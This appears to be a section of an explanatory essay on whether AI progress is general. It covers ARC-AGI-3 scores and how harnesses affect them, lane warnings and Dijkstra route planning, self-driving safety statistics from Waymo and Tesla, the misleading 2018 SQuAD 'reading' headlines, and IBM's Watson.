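To find out what made the games hard, Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of the rules but no advice on strategy. It won 69 games, compared with 18 when it had to discover the rules itself. So Gemini could follow unfamiliar rules but had trouble discovering them. AlphaZero didn't have to discover the rules of its games, because DeepMind supplied them.

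### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

The largest improvement on unfamiliar games has been on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It has 135 turn-based puzzle games on a coloured grid, with no instructions or stated goal. People with no prior knowledge solved all of them. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

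The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level that a model completes, it earns

(human actions / model actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A model that needs twice as many actions as that person earns 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would earn 1%. Later levels count for more.

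This makes the scores easy to misread. ARC Prize planned to stop a model at about five times the human action count, and a level completed just before that point would earn 4%. An overall score below 1% therefore means that the models completed almost no levels. A score of 63% could mean that a model completed every level with about a quarter more actions than a strong human player, or that it played some levels perfectly and failed others.

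| 2026 | Model | Score | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50%, as rescored in April | ARC Prize's official test |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | ARC Prize's official test |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | ARC Prize's official test |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's test, with two extra settings |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |

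A *harness* is the software around a model that passes it the task, manages its memory and carries out its actions. GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice in July with very different scores because of the harness. In the official test, the software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to keep working out the game again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes to the harness. One setting kept the reasoning from earlier steps. The other, called *compaction*, summarized older material when the record became too long, instead of cutting it off. With both settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official test.

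A harness can also contain knowledge of the game, so a high score may partly reflect the work of the people who built the harness. ARC Prize and Duke University tested Opus 4.6 with a harness that people had built for one game. It scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence rather than the engineers'.

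In a response included in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that are available to all of a company's customers, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. This harness does not depend on any one company's features, while the Provider Adapter harness adds memory-management features that OpenAI designed. The Standard score is the one to use for like-for-like comparisons, because rival models can be tested under the same conditions. The 99.9% Provider Adapter score is better evidence of what a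 customer could get from the model with OpenAI's software.

Both scores come from the same day, so the rise from 62.7% to 99.9% does not show progress over time. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in July to Astra's 62.7% in September is harder to interpret, because some of it may reflect better handling of memory, given how much two settings had improved the older model's score.

#### Better reasoning or better preparation

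ARC Prize credited Opus 5's July result to stronger logical reasoning. The model had rewritten some puzzles in algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the result could also reflect training on similar puzzles, even without access to the private ones.

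On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. But in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits a model trained on similar games, though he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used.

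Battleday and colleagues also tested Prime Agent, a product that runs Opus 5 in a more elaborate harness. Prime Agent had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but on the hardest DiG-bench games it did no better than Opus 5 in a basic harness.

It is also unclear how much of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 lay in reading the grid. Battleday and colleagues translated five of its games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.37% on the benchmark at its launch, beat all five in about as many steps as people. This suggests that reading the grid was a large part of the difficulty. ARC Prize drew the opposite conclusion from the Duke experiment, since Opus 4.6 could evidently perceive the game that it played well. But the harness for that game was hand-made and may have helped with perception, and five translated games are a small sample. If perception was a large part of the problem,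 some of the rise in scores since March reflects better grid reading rather than better rule discovery.

### How much of Togelius's claim survives

Language models can now win some unfamiliar games, so it is no longer accurate to say without qualification that they will almost certainly fail at one. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on turn-based puzzles with the Standard harness, and Opus 5 had 50 wins on DiG-bench, where the games were new and most were private. Training on the genre could explain part of these results, but the models still had to discover each game's particular rules.

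This is also the kind of evidence that Brundage found missing in 2016. OpenAI used the same model weights for every puzzle, and those weights are also used to write software and answer questions. DeepMind, by contrast, trained a separate network for each of chess, shogi and Go.

Many of the games in the challenge based on the top 100 games last for hours and don't wait for the player, whereas ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench allow a model unlimited time to think between moves. In one study by Luo and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on four benchmarks fell by 34.5 points, to 17.6, when the games didn't pause for it to think. A much smaller model trained on recorded gameplay lost only 4.4 points and finished ahead, at 29.5.

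Another study used GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond. When the games paused for each response, it beat a faster decision-making model in five of six types of game. When they didn't pause, it averaged 1.51 on a scale of 0 to 100, while the faster model averaged 13.51. Slow responses may be easier to fix than an inability to discover rules, but a model with a 19-second delay will lose most action games.

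Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have continued to rise. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a provider adapter, and that a team called Tufa Labs had won the benchmark's own competition with 72.56%, using a program that runs offline. The Tufa Labs score is higher than GPT-6 Astra's on the Standard harness, although the two tests may not be directly comparable. A program entered in a contest for one benchmark may be useless for anything else, so a high score on unfamiliar games does not by itself show that the system is general.

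## Lane warnings, route planners and self-driving cars

Kaplan's other example is the lane warning and the route planner. A driver in 2017 could use both in the same car on the same trip, but the two systems had little else in common.

### From camera image to beep

A lane-departure warning repeats the same few steps many times a second:

1. A camera behind the windscreen takes a picture of the road.
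2. Software finds the lane lines in the picture. Older versions look for sharp changes from dark road to bright paint and fit a smooth curve through them. Newer ones often use a neural network trained on pictures in which people have marked the lines.
3. The software uses the camera's height and angle to convert positions in the picture into distances on the road.
4. It compares several pictures to find how fast the car is moving sideways, then divides the distance to the line by that speed. The result is the estimated time until the wheel crosses the line.
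5. If that time is below a set threshold and the indicator is off, the car beeps.

Suppose the wheel is 0.4 metres from the line and the car is drifting towards it at 0.5 metres per second. The wheel will reach the line in 0.8 seconds, so a system with a one-second threshold beeps. At 0.2 metres per second, the wheel would take two seconds to reach the line, so the system doesn't beep. A longer threshold gives more warning, but it also beeps at drivers who just like to keep close to the line, and some of them will switch the feature off.

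### A route through four junctions

A route planner works on a *graph*, here a list of junctions and the roads between them, with a travel time for each road, so it needs no camera. Suppose a driver wants to get from A to D on a map with four junctions, A, B, C and D. The road from A to B takes 4 minutes, A to C takes 2, C to B takes 1, B to D takes 5 and C to D takes 8.

The classic method, which the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, keeps the best time found so far for each junction. It repeatedly picks the nearest remaining junction, marks its time as final, and checks whether going through it shortens the trip to its neighbours.

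| Junction fixed | Best time to B | Best time to C | Best time to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 0 minutes | 4 | 2 | unknown |
| C, at 2 minutes | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| B, at 3 minutes | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| D, at 8 minutes | 3 | 2 | 8 |

The fastest route is A, C, B, D, even though there is a direct road from A to B. If a traffic jam makes the drive from C to B take 3 minutes instead of 1, the same calculation gives A, B, D, which takes 9 minutes. Route planners for real maps, which have millions of junctions, save time by calculating many shortcuts in advance.

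A sharper camera would improve the lane warning without changing any number in the table, and a faster graph search would not make the beep sound sooner. The route planner is closer in technique to Deep Blue, which also searched through possible moves, than to the lane warning in the same car. A lane warning that uses a neural network is closer to AlphaGo's policy network. Kaplan's example was correct for the cars on sale when he wrote.

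### Who is responsible for the driving

A self-driving car has to follow the lane and the route, and do much more. Engineers describe a system's progress using six levels from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. The levels depend on what the human has to do, as Brooks explains in *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, so they don't measure how clever the software is.

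| Level | What the car does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings at most | Drive |
| 1 | Helps with steering or speed | Drive, ready to take full control at any time |
| 2 | Handles steering and speed together | Watch the road and step in when the system fails to respond |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Take over when the car requests it |
| 4 | Drives within a limited area or set of conditions | Nothing, within those limits |
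| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

The lane warning is Level 0. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), despite its name, is Level 2. Waymo's driverless taxis are usually described as Level 4. When Brooks (2026) published *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, nobody claimed to have reached Level 5.

To a passenger, Level 2 and Level 4 can look the same for hours. What separates them is who catches the mistakes.

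### Once an hour against once a year

Most drivers would be impressed by a system that drives well but needs a human to correct it once an hour. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one correction every 30 miles.

Human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the areas where Waymo operates, or roughly one every 265,000 miles, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At 30 miles an hour, a person would have to drive day and night for a year to cover that distance. One correction an hour is nearly 9,000 times as frequent as one injury crash per year of nonstop driving.

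Not every missed correction would hurt someone. But even if only one in a hundred did, the system driving alone would injure someone every 3,000 miles, about 88 times as often as people do. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so people drive more than two million times as far per death as the system drives between hourly corrections.

This is why a very good Level 2 system may be far from Level 4. Cutting its errors by 90% in a year would be remarkable, but in this example the system would still have about nine times as many injury crashes as human drivers. A second 90% cut would bring it roughly to the human rate. Both figures rest on the generous assumption that 99 in 100 missed corrections are harmless. If every missed correction caused an injury, reaching the human rate would take four such cuts.

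### What a demonstration drive can show

A system that needs a correction every 30 miles on average would complete a 10-mile demonstration without one about 72% of the time. A company that filmed three attempts would almost certainly have at least one with no corrections to publish.

If a failure happens on average *r* times per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is 3, so after *n* miles without a failure, an observer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/*n*. After 100 such miles, for example, that limit is one failure every 33 miles. To show that its injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers, a car would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash, and roughly 250 million miles without a fatal one to show the same for deaths.

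Even these figures hold only if the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later. Engineers usually run a demonstration on a route they know well and on a day they choose.

The rare cases are also varied. *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts chess, where no unexpected piece can appear on the board, with roads, where a driver may meet tumbleweed, a blizzard or a sheet of styrofoam. If there were a thousand kinds of oddity, and each turned up once in ten million miles, a car would meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average. Fixing a hundred of them would raise that to only about 11,000 miles. Brooks argues that people cope by using general knowledge unrelated to driving, and that a system without it needs training for each case.

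During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, stationary Waymo cars blocked junctions. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. According to the company's explanation, which Brooks reproduces, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests caused a backlog. The confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. Cars that run the same software tend to get stuck in the same way at the same time, whereas human drivers would have made separate decisions.

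### From separate modules to one network

For years, engineers built self-driving cars as a chain of modules. One found lanes and objects, another predicted where the objects would go, another planned a path, and the last controlled the steering and brakes. Different teams could build different modules using different techniques, which is close to Kaplan's picture of engineers assembling unrelated tools.

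The alternative is to train one network *end to end*, from camera images to driving commands. A month after Kaplan's essay, the same magazine described an experimental Nvidia car that had learned by watching a human drive and followed no instructions from a programmer. Slashdot's *A Big Problem With AI* quotes the passage. Nvidia's engineers had published the details in 2016. Their network learned to steer from about 72 hours of driving, and they reported that it steered by itself about 98% of the time on a typical trip. They counted each human intervention as six seconds, which works out to one intervention about every five minutes.

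Tesla moved its customers' cars to this approach in 2024. The company said version 12 of its driving software replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets with a single network trained on video. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said in October 2025 that some choices are hard to write down as rules, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. He also argued that modules lose information when they pass simplified results to each other.

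Tesla said in its notes for version 14, from the same month, that it had added navigation and routing to the network so that the car could deal with blocked roads and detours. This bears directly on Kaplan's example, because the network that keeps the car in its lane now also does part of the route planning. The network still needs map data, since camera images don't show which of two roads leads to the airport.

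Waymo has borrowed more from general-purpose models. In 2024, its researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Gemini, the Google model family behind SIMA 2. They trained it to plan a path, detect objects and map the road layout, and it did better at each task when trained on all three together. This is transfer, but only between driving tasks. EMMA could process only a few camera frames at a time, did not use the laser and radar sensors on Waymo's cars, and needed a lot of computing power.

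In December 2025 Waymo described the design its cars use on the road. One part reacts quickly, combining data from cameras, radar and *lidar*, which measures distance with laser pulses. A second part, trained using Gemini, handles unusual scenes that need more interpretation. Waymo gave the example of a burning vehicle ahead. There may be room to pass it, but a sensible driver would turn round. The company first trains large models, then trains smaller ones to copy them that can run in the car. Separate software checks each planned path before the car follows it.

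Nvidia took a similar approach in Alpamayo-R1, published in October 2025. The model starts from a general vision and language model and produces a short written explanation along with a path. Nvidia reported that its planning accuracy on difficult cases was up to 12% better than that of a version that produced only paths. This result came mostly from recorded and simulated driving, so it is weak evidence about crash rates.

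These designs weaken Kaplan's unstated assumption that his tools share no common source of improvement. A better version of Gemini can now improve a chatbot and, after more training, a self-driving taxi. But the taxi's network is a separate system with its own weights, and it isn't used for unrelated tasks such as legal advice. Much of the rest is also specific to driving, including detailed maps, path checks, remote staff, months of testing in each new city, and the lidar and radar that Waymo uses but Tesla doesn't. A new chatbot can reach users everywhere in a day, but a better driving model has to go through most of that work before it carries a passenger.

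### Driverless miles

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. According to El Español, the cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. At junctions, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected from human drivers over the same distance.

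Waymo reports on its own safety page that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer. That implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. Three is a small number, but even nine would have been 84% below the human figure. Deaths are too rare to compare with much confidence, because human drivers at the national average would have had only about three over that distance.

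Waymo calculates these figures itself. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covers the first 56.7 million miles, is by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for the company. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, also studied about 50 million driverless miles. Self-driving companies report even trivial bumps, so the researchers estimated which crashes a human driver would have had to report to the police. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The 68% and the 82% measure different kinds of crash, so the difference between them is not evidence of improvement or exaggeration.

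Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week across 15 markets in 2026, as UA.News relays in *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

A self-driving system can have a good average safety record and still have a serious weakness. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos drove into a freeway construction zone in California. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The state banned the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways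 after ban in California*. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in its injury rate. Similar incidents had occurred in May. Construction zones are common, but each has its own arrangement of cones, workers and machines.

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. Its taxis covered 3.1 million miles without an employee on board between 22 January and 18 October 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). Tesla counted no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag crashes and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist.

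The formula from the demonstration drive implies that a driver only as safe as a human would cover that distance without an airbag crash about 1.7% of the time, so the count of zero airbag crashes is fairly good evidence of safer driving. The same driver would avoid hitting a pedestrian or cyclist about 59% of the time, so the zero for those collisions is almost no evidence. Tesla's injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact, so it left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and someone went to hospital.

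The routes were also easier than average. Tesla's taxis mainly use slower roads and mostly avoid highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that in October the federal road safety regulator was reviewing a petition alleging that the taxis sped in school zones. In December Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this might include supervised driving.

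### Supervised miles

Tesla's customers have driven much farther than that with the supervised version, over 16 billion kilometres (10 billion miles) by the company's count. *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, repeats this figure and Tesla's claim that the supervised version is seven times safer than a human driver. But people were supervising the software on these drives, and each crash they prevented improved the record, so nobody can tell from the total how the software would have done alone.

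In October 2025, regulators opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In March 2026, they moved a separate investigation of about 3.2 million cars to a more advanced stage. It examines how the system performs in glare, dust and other conditions that reduce visibility, as Digital Trends reported in *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

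In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), a critic who writes as Motorhead added highway and city figures to get a count of 950 airbag crashes with Tesla's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026. Customers drove many more miles than the year before, so we can't tell from the count alone whether the system became less safe. Neither the critic's count nor Tesla's claim can be compared with Waymo's injury rate, which comes from cars with nobody at the wheel.

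### What people forecast

| Forecast | Made | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder: driverless cars by 2017 | 2012 | Missed |
| Car and technology executives: 18 forecasts due by 2025 | around 2017 | All missed, in Brooks's judgement |
| Brooks: a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, not before 2032 | 2018 | Disputed |
| Brooks: driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities, not before 2028 | 2018 | On course, with Waymo in 15 markets |
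| Tesla: customers' cars driving unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027 | 2026 | Open |

Brin's forecast appears in Marcus's podcast *Humans vs. Machines*. The executives' forecasts come from a list that Brooks has republished for years. Brooks says none of the events forecast to happen by 2025 had happened by January 2026.

Brooks judges his own forecasts, which matters most for the 2032 one. He concedes that by the start of 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the one he had described. He doesn't count it as driverless because remote staff give the cars instructions when they get stuck, which he says people believe happens every few miles. Waymo doesn't publish how often this happens. The SAE definitions allow remote advice at Level 4 as long as the car can bring itself to a safe stop, so by that standard his forecast was about eight years too pessimistic.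 His forecast of how slowly the service would spread was much closer. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he agreed to count Waymo's service towards the 50 cities and still expected to be right.

His view of Tesla has held up less well. In January 2026 he wrote that its robotaxi effort was not on a path to becoming a real service, and mid-year he wrote that all its taxis had a human driver either inside or in a car behind. By October, by Tesla's own figures, the taxis had driven millions of miles in six cities with no employee on board, though the company is still far from matching Waymo's record.

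Tesla's forecast for 2027 is also narrower than its promises of a car that could drive itself across the country. According to UA.News, customers' cars would drive unsupervised only as part of Tesla's taxi network, in areas where the network already operates. The same car would be at Level 4 when driving for the network in those areas and at Level 2 otherwise.

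## How a result becomes a misleading headline

Kaplan blamed news stories for the public's belief that machines are getting smarter. A reading test from January 2018 is a good case for checking his claim, because there are records of how the researchers, the company's press office, several newsrooms and at least one reader described the result.

### "Computers are getting better than humans at reading"

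The test was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer is always a string of words in the paragraph, so a program only has to choose where to start and stop copying. For example, if the question is what causes precipitation to fall, the program should copy the word "gravity".

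There are two ways to score an answer. *Exact match* counts an answer as right only if it is identical to one a worker gave. *F1* gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the accepted answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and someone answers "monsoon trough", exact match gives 0% and F1 gives 67%.

To calculate the human score, the researchers graded one worker's answer to each question against the other workers' answers. Most of the human "mistakes" were disagreements about where an answer should end, as in the monsoon example. The researchers suggested that workers spend 24 seconds on each question, and workers earned six cents per question at that pace.

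The Chinese company Alibaba entered a neural network. Wang, Yan and Wu (2018), in *Multi-Granularity Hierarchical Attention Fusion Networks for Reading Comprehension and Question Answering*, give its results:

| | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Alibaba, 15 trained copies combined | 82.4% | 88.6% |
| Alibaba, one copy | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| Alibaba, 15 copies, with misleading text added to the paragraphs | not given | 54.8% |

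The paper accurately says that Alibaba was "among the first to surpass human EM [exact match] performance" on SQuAD. The lead was 0.136 percentage points, or one question in about 735, and people still scored higher on F1.

*Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, an article on Alibaba's news site Alizila, explained that the winning score was for exact match but left out the F1 score. It also presented a win on one measure of one test as a general ability, quoting Luo Si, the company's chief scientist for language processing, on "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension".

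The headlines went further. WTKR's *Computers are getting better than humans at reading* (2018), a CNN story on a local television station's website, began "The robots are coming, and they can read." Fortune's headline was *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), and Newsweek's *Robots Can Now Read Better Than Humans* added that millions of jobs were at risk. Fortune also reported that the model had answered more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, and about 80% of it was training material with answers that people had marked by hand.

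A student columnist then wrote in The Daily Campus' *Computers read better than humans* (2018) that "such technology can even operate self-driving cars." The CNN story had mentioned self-driving cars in a separate paragraph about artificial intelligence in general, and she reasonably assumed that the reading program and the cars used the same technology. The claim about jobs also changed. Luo said the program could reduce the need for human input in customer service. CNN reported that he had acknowledged likely job losses, and the column said he had claimed that workers were already losing their jobs.

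Alibaba's paper came out only that summer, so reporters could not have checked the press release against it. But SQuAD's public leaderboard listed both scores, and six months before the press release, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) had shown that adding misleading sentences to the paragraphs could fool such programs. In one case, a program had to name the quarterback who was 38 in one Super Bowl. After Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in an invented "Champ Bowl", the program answered "Jeff Dean". The last row of the table comes from this kind of test.

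Some journalists did better. O'Brien's Associated Press article, *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (2018), told readers not to expect a literary analysis of *War and Peace*. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) rated the claim false two weeks after the headlines and quoted one of the test's creators as saying that elementary school reading exercises are harder than the test.

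### Performance and competence

The columnist's inference would have been sensible if the reader had been a person. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) distinguishes *performance*, success at a particular task, from *competence*, the broader ability we expect from a person who succeeds at it. Brooks returned to the idea in a 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review. If a stranger gives us clear directions in a foreign city, we assume she can also explain how to pay on the bus. If someone says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume he knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that nobody can eat one. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the caption but could not answer any questions.

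In people, one ability is good evidence of the other because both come from the same general knowledge. Researchers later measured how far this holds for reading by collecting new questions in the SQuAD format about New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. People's F1 scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points compared with the Wikipedia questions, while the programs' scores fell by an average of 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points. Someone who can answer questions about Wikipedia can nearly always answer them about a product review, but it was much less safe to assume this of a program.

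Brooks's example is out of date, since a current general-purpose model can caption the photograph and answer his questions about Frisbees. The gap between performance and competence is smaller for such a model than for a captioning program, by an amount that depends on the task. A person's abilities are still a poor guide to which tasks the model will fail.

Brooks also blames *suitcase words*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for words that hold many meanings. "Learning", for example, covers both learning to use chopsticks and learning one's way around a city. Brooks says researchers and their press offices are eager to claim progress on one instance of such a concept, and the headline then uses the general word without mentioning the specific instance. This happened with "reading" in January 2018.

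### Names that promise too much

A misleading headline often starts with the scientists who build a benchmark and name it after the ability they hope to measure. In April 2024 Nature ran a headline saying that AI now beats humans at basic tasks. It was based on a Stanford report that AI systems had nearly matched or overtaken people on benchmarks for reading comprehension, image classification and competition mathematics. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is not the same as beating them at the ability. She calls such names *wishful mnemonics*, a term the AI researcher Drew McDermott used in the 1970s for names like UNDERSTAND that programmers gave their routines.

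Mitchell lists four reasons why a high score can mislead. The questions may have been in the training data. The system may have trained on very similar questions. It may rely on a shortcut. For example, a program for spotting skin cancer used the rulers in photographs as a clue, because doctors more often put a ruler beside a malignant growth. Even without these problems, a score may not predict success outside the test as well as it does for people. This last reason is Brooks's distinction applied to exams. A company can test a job applicant's arithmetic with ten sums because anyone who gets them right can almost certainly do an eleventh.

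Benchmark scores still have value, and Mitchell calls AI's progress astounding. SQuAD's creators responded to its weaknesses by making it harder. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added questions that the given paragraph does not answer, because programs tended to guess at such questions instead of leaving them blank. A strong program that scored 86% on the old version scored 66% on the new one.

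The word "AI" can also mislead when it is the subject of a sentence. Axios' *AI can beat humans only one game at a time* reported in December 2017 that AI "has beat expert humans at Go, Pac-Man and Texas Hold'Em." Three separate teams had built the programs, and none of the programs could play the other games. When a newspaper writes that Britain has won medals in rowing, cycling and boxing, readers know that a country sends a team, but many don't know that "AI" can likewise refer to several separate programs. The Axios headline was accurate, but the sentence underneath could still leave the impression that one program had won at all three games.

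### What studies of the news have found

English-language news coverage of AI is more negative in North America than in China, India and the Middle East, which would be surprising if the press mainly sold excitement. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) analysed 12,924 articles published by 12 news organisations in these regions between January 2022 and September 2024. Of these, 8,924 were about AI and the rest were for comparison. Two language models labelled each article's tone and the lesson it conveyed. An AI article had a 33.1% chance of being negative in North America and between 12.8% and 14.7% elsewhere. North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson.

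Most of that caution seems to come from the general habits of North American news. The comparison articles there were even more negative, at 40.8%, and the 15.1-point gap shrank to 5.0 points once the researchers accounted for tone. Other media differ more sharply. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a literature review, cites an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found almost no mention of risk.

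These figures weaken the complaint that reporters only praise AI. But they measure tone, and an alarming story can exaggerate as much as an enthusiastic one. Newsweek's headline about reading robots was thoroughly negative, yet it credited the programs with an ability they didn't have.

The best evidence on where exaggeration starts comes from medicine. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the original papers and 668 news stories. A third of the releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues,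 2019) notes that exaggeration did not appear to win a study more coverage.

This association is strong, but reporters might have exaggerated the same findings without help from press releases. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found that the share of overstated releases fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first study was widely publicized. This is only suggestive, because the fall could have been chance and the drop in exaggerated news stories was not statistically significant. It is also a guess that AI press releases work the same way, though Alibaba's fits the pattern.

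There is even less evidence about readers. Critics often object to human-like wording, such as saying that a model "thinks", because they expect it to inflate people's beliefs about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 American adults, who answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some participants read about how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". Other groups read articles about recommendation systems, also in two versions.

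The wording had little or no effect on whether people expected AI to replace human workers, whether they feared losing control of it, or whom they would hold responsible for harm. A fifth group read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views did change, so the experiment could detect a shift. Two earlier studies also found no overall effect from such wording.

A single session can't rule out a gradual effect from years of reading. The experiment also kept the facts the same in both versions, whereas the headlines of January 2018 got the facts wrong. Telling readers that computers read better than people misinforms them, however neutral the wording. On this evidence, editors should worry more about what a story claims than about which verbs it uses.

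### Watson

Companies can also infer competence from performance, as IBM did at great expense. In February 2011, its Watson computer won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's two most successful champions. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

Watson ran on 90 servers with no internet connection and received each clue as text. It then worked through these steps:

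1. It analysed the clue to find out what sort of answer it needed, such as a person or a city.
2. It searched a store of text that included all of Wikipedia and collected hundreds of possible answers.
3. More than 100 scoring methods rated each candidate. One might check whether the dates fitted, and another how closely a passage matched the clue.
4. A formula, tuned on old *Jeopardy!* clues, combined the ratings into a level of confidence. Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence was high enough.

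Watson sometimes made mistakes that no human champion would. One clue in the category "U.S. Cities" described a city with one airport named after a Second World War hero and another named after a battle. Watson answered Toronto, but the correct answer was Chicago. Watson's confidence in its answer was low, and it had bet only $947.

The day after the final broadcast, IBM and the speech-recognition company Nuance announced they would adapt Watson for health care. They said it could help doctors identify the most likely diagnosis and treatment options, and they expected the first products in 18 to 24 months. Critics of AI call this kind of expectation the first-step fallacy.

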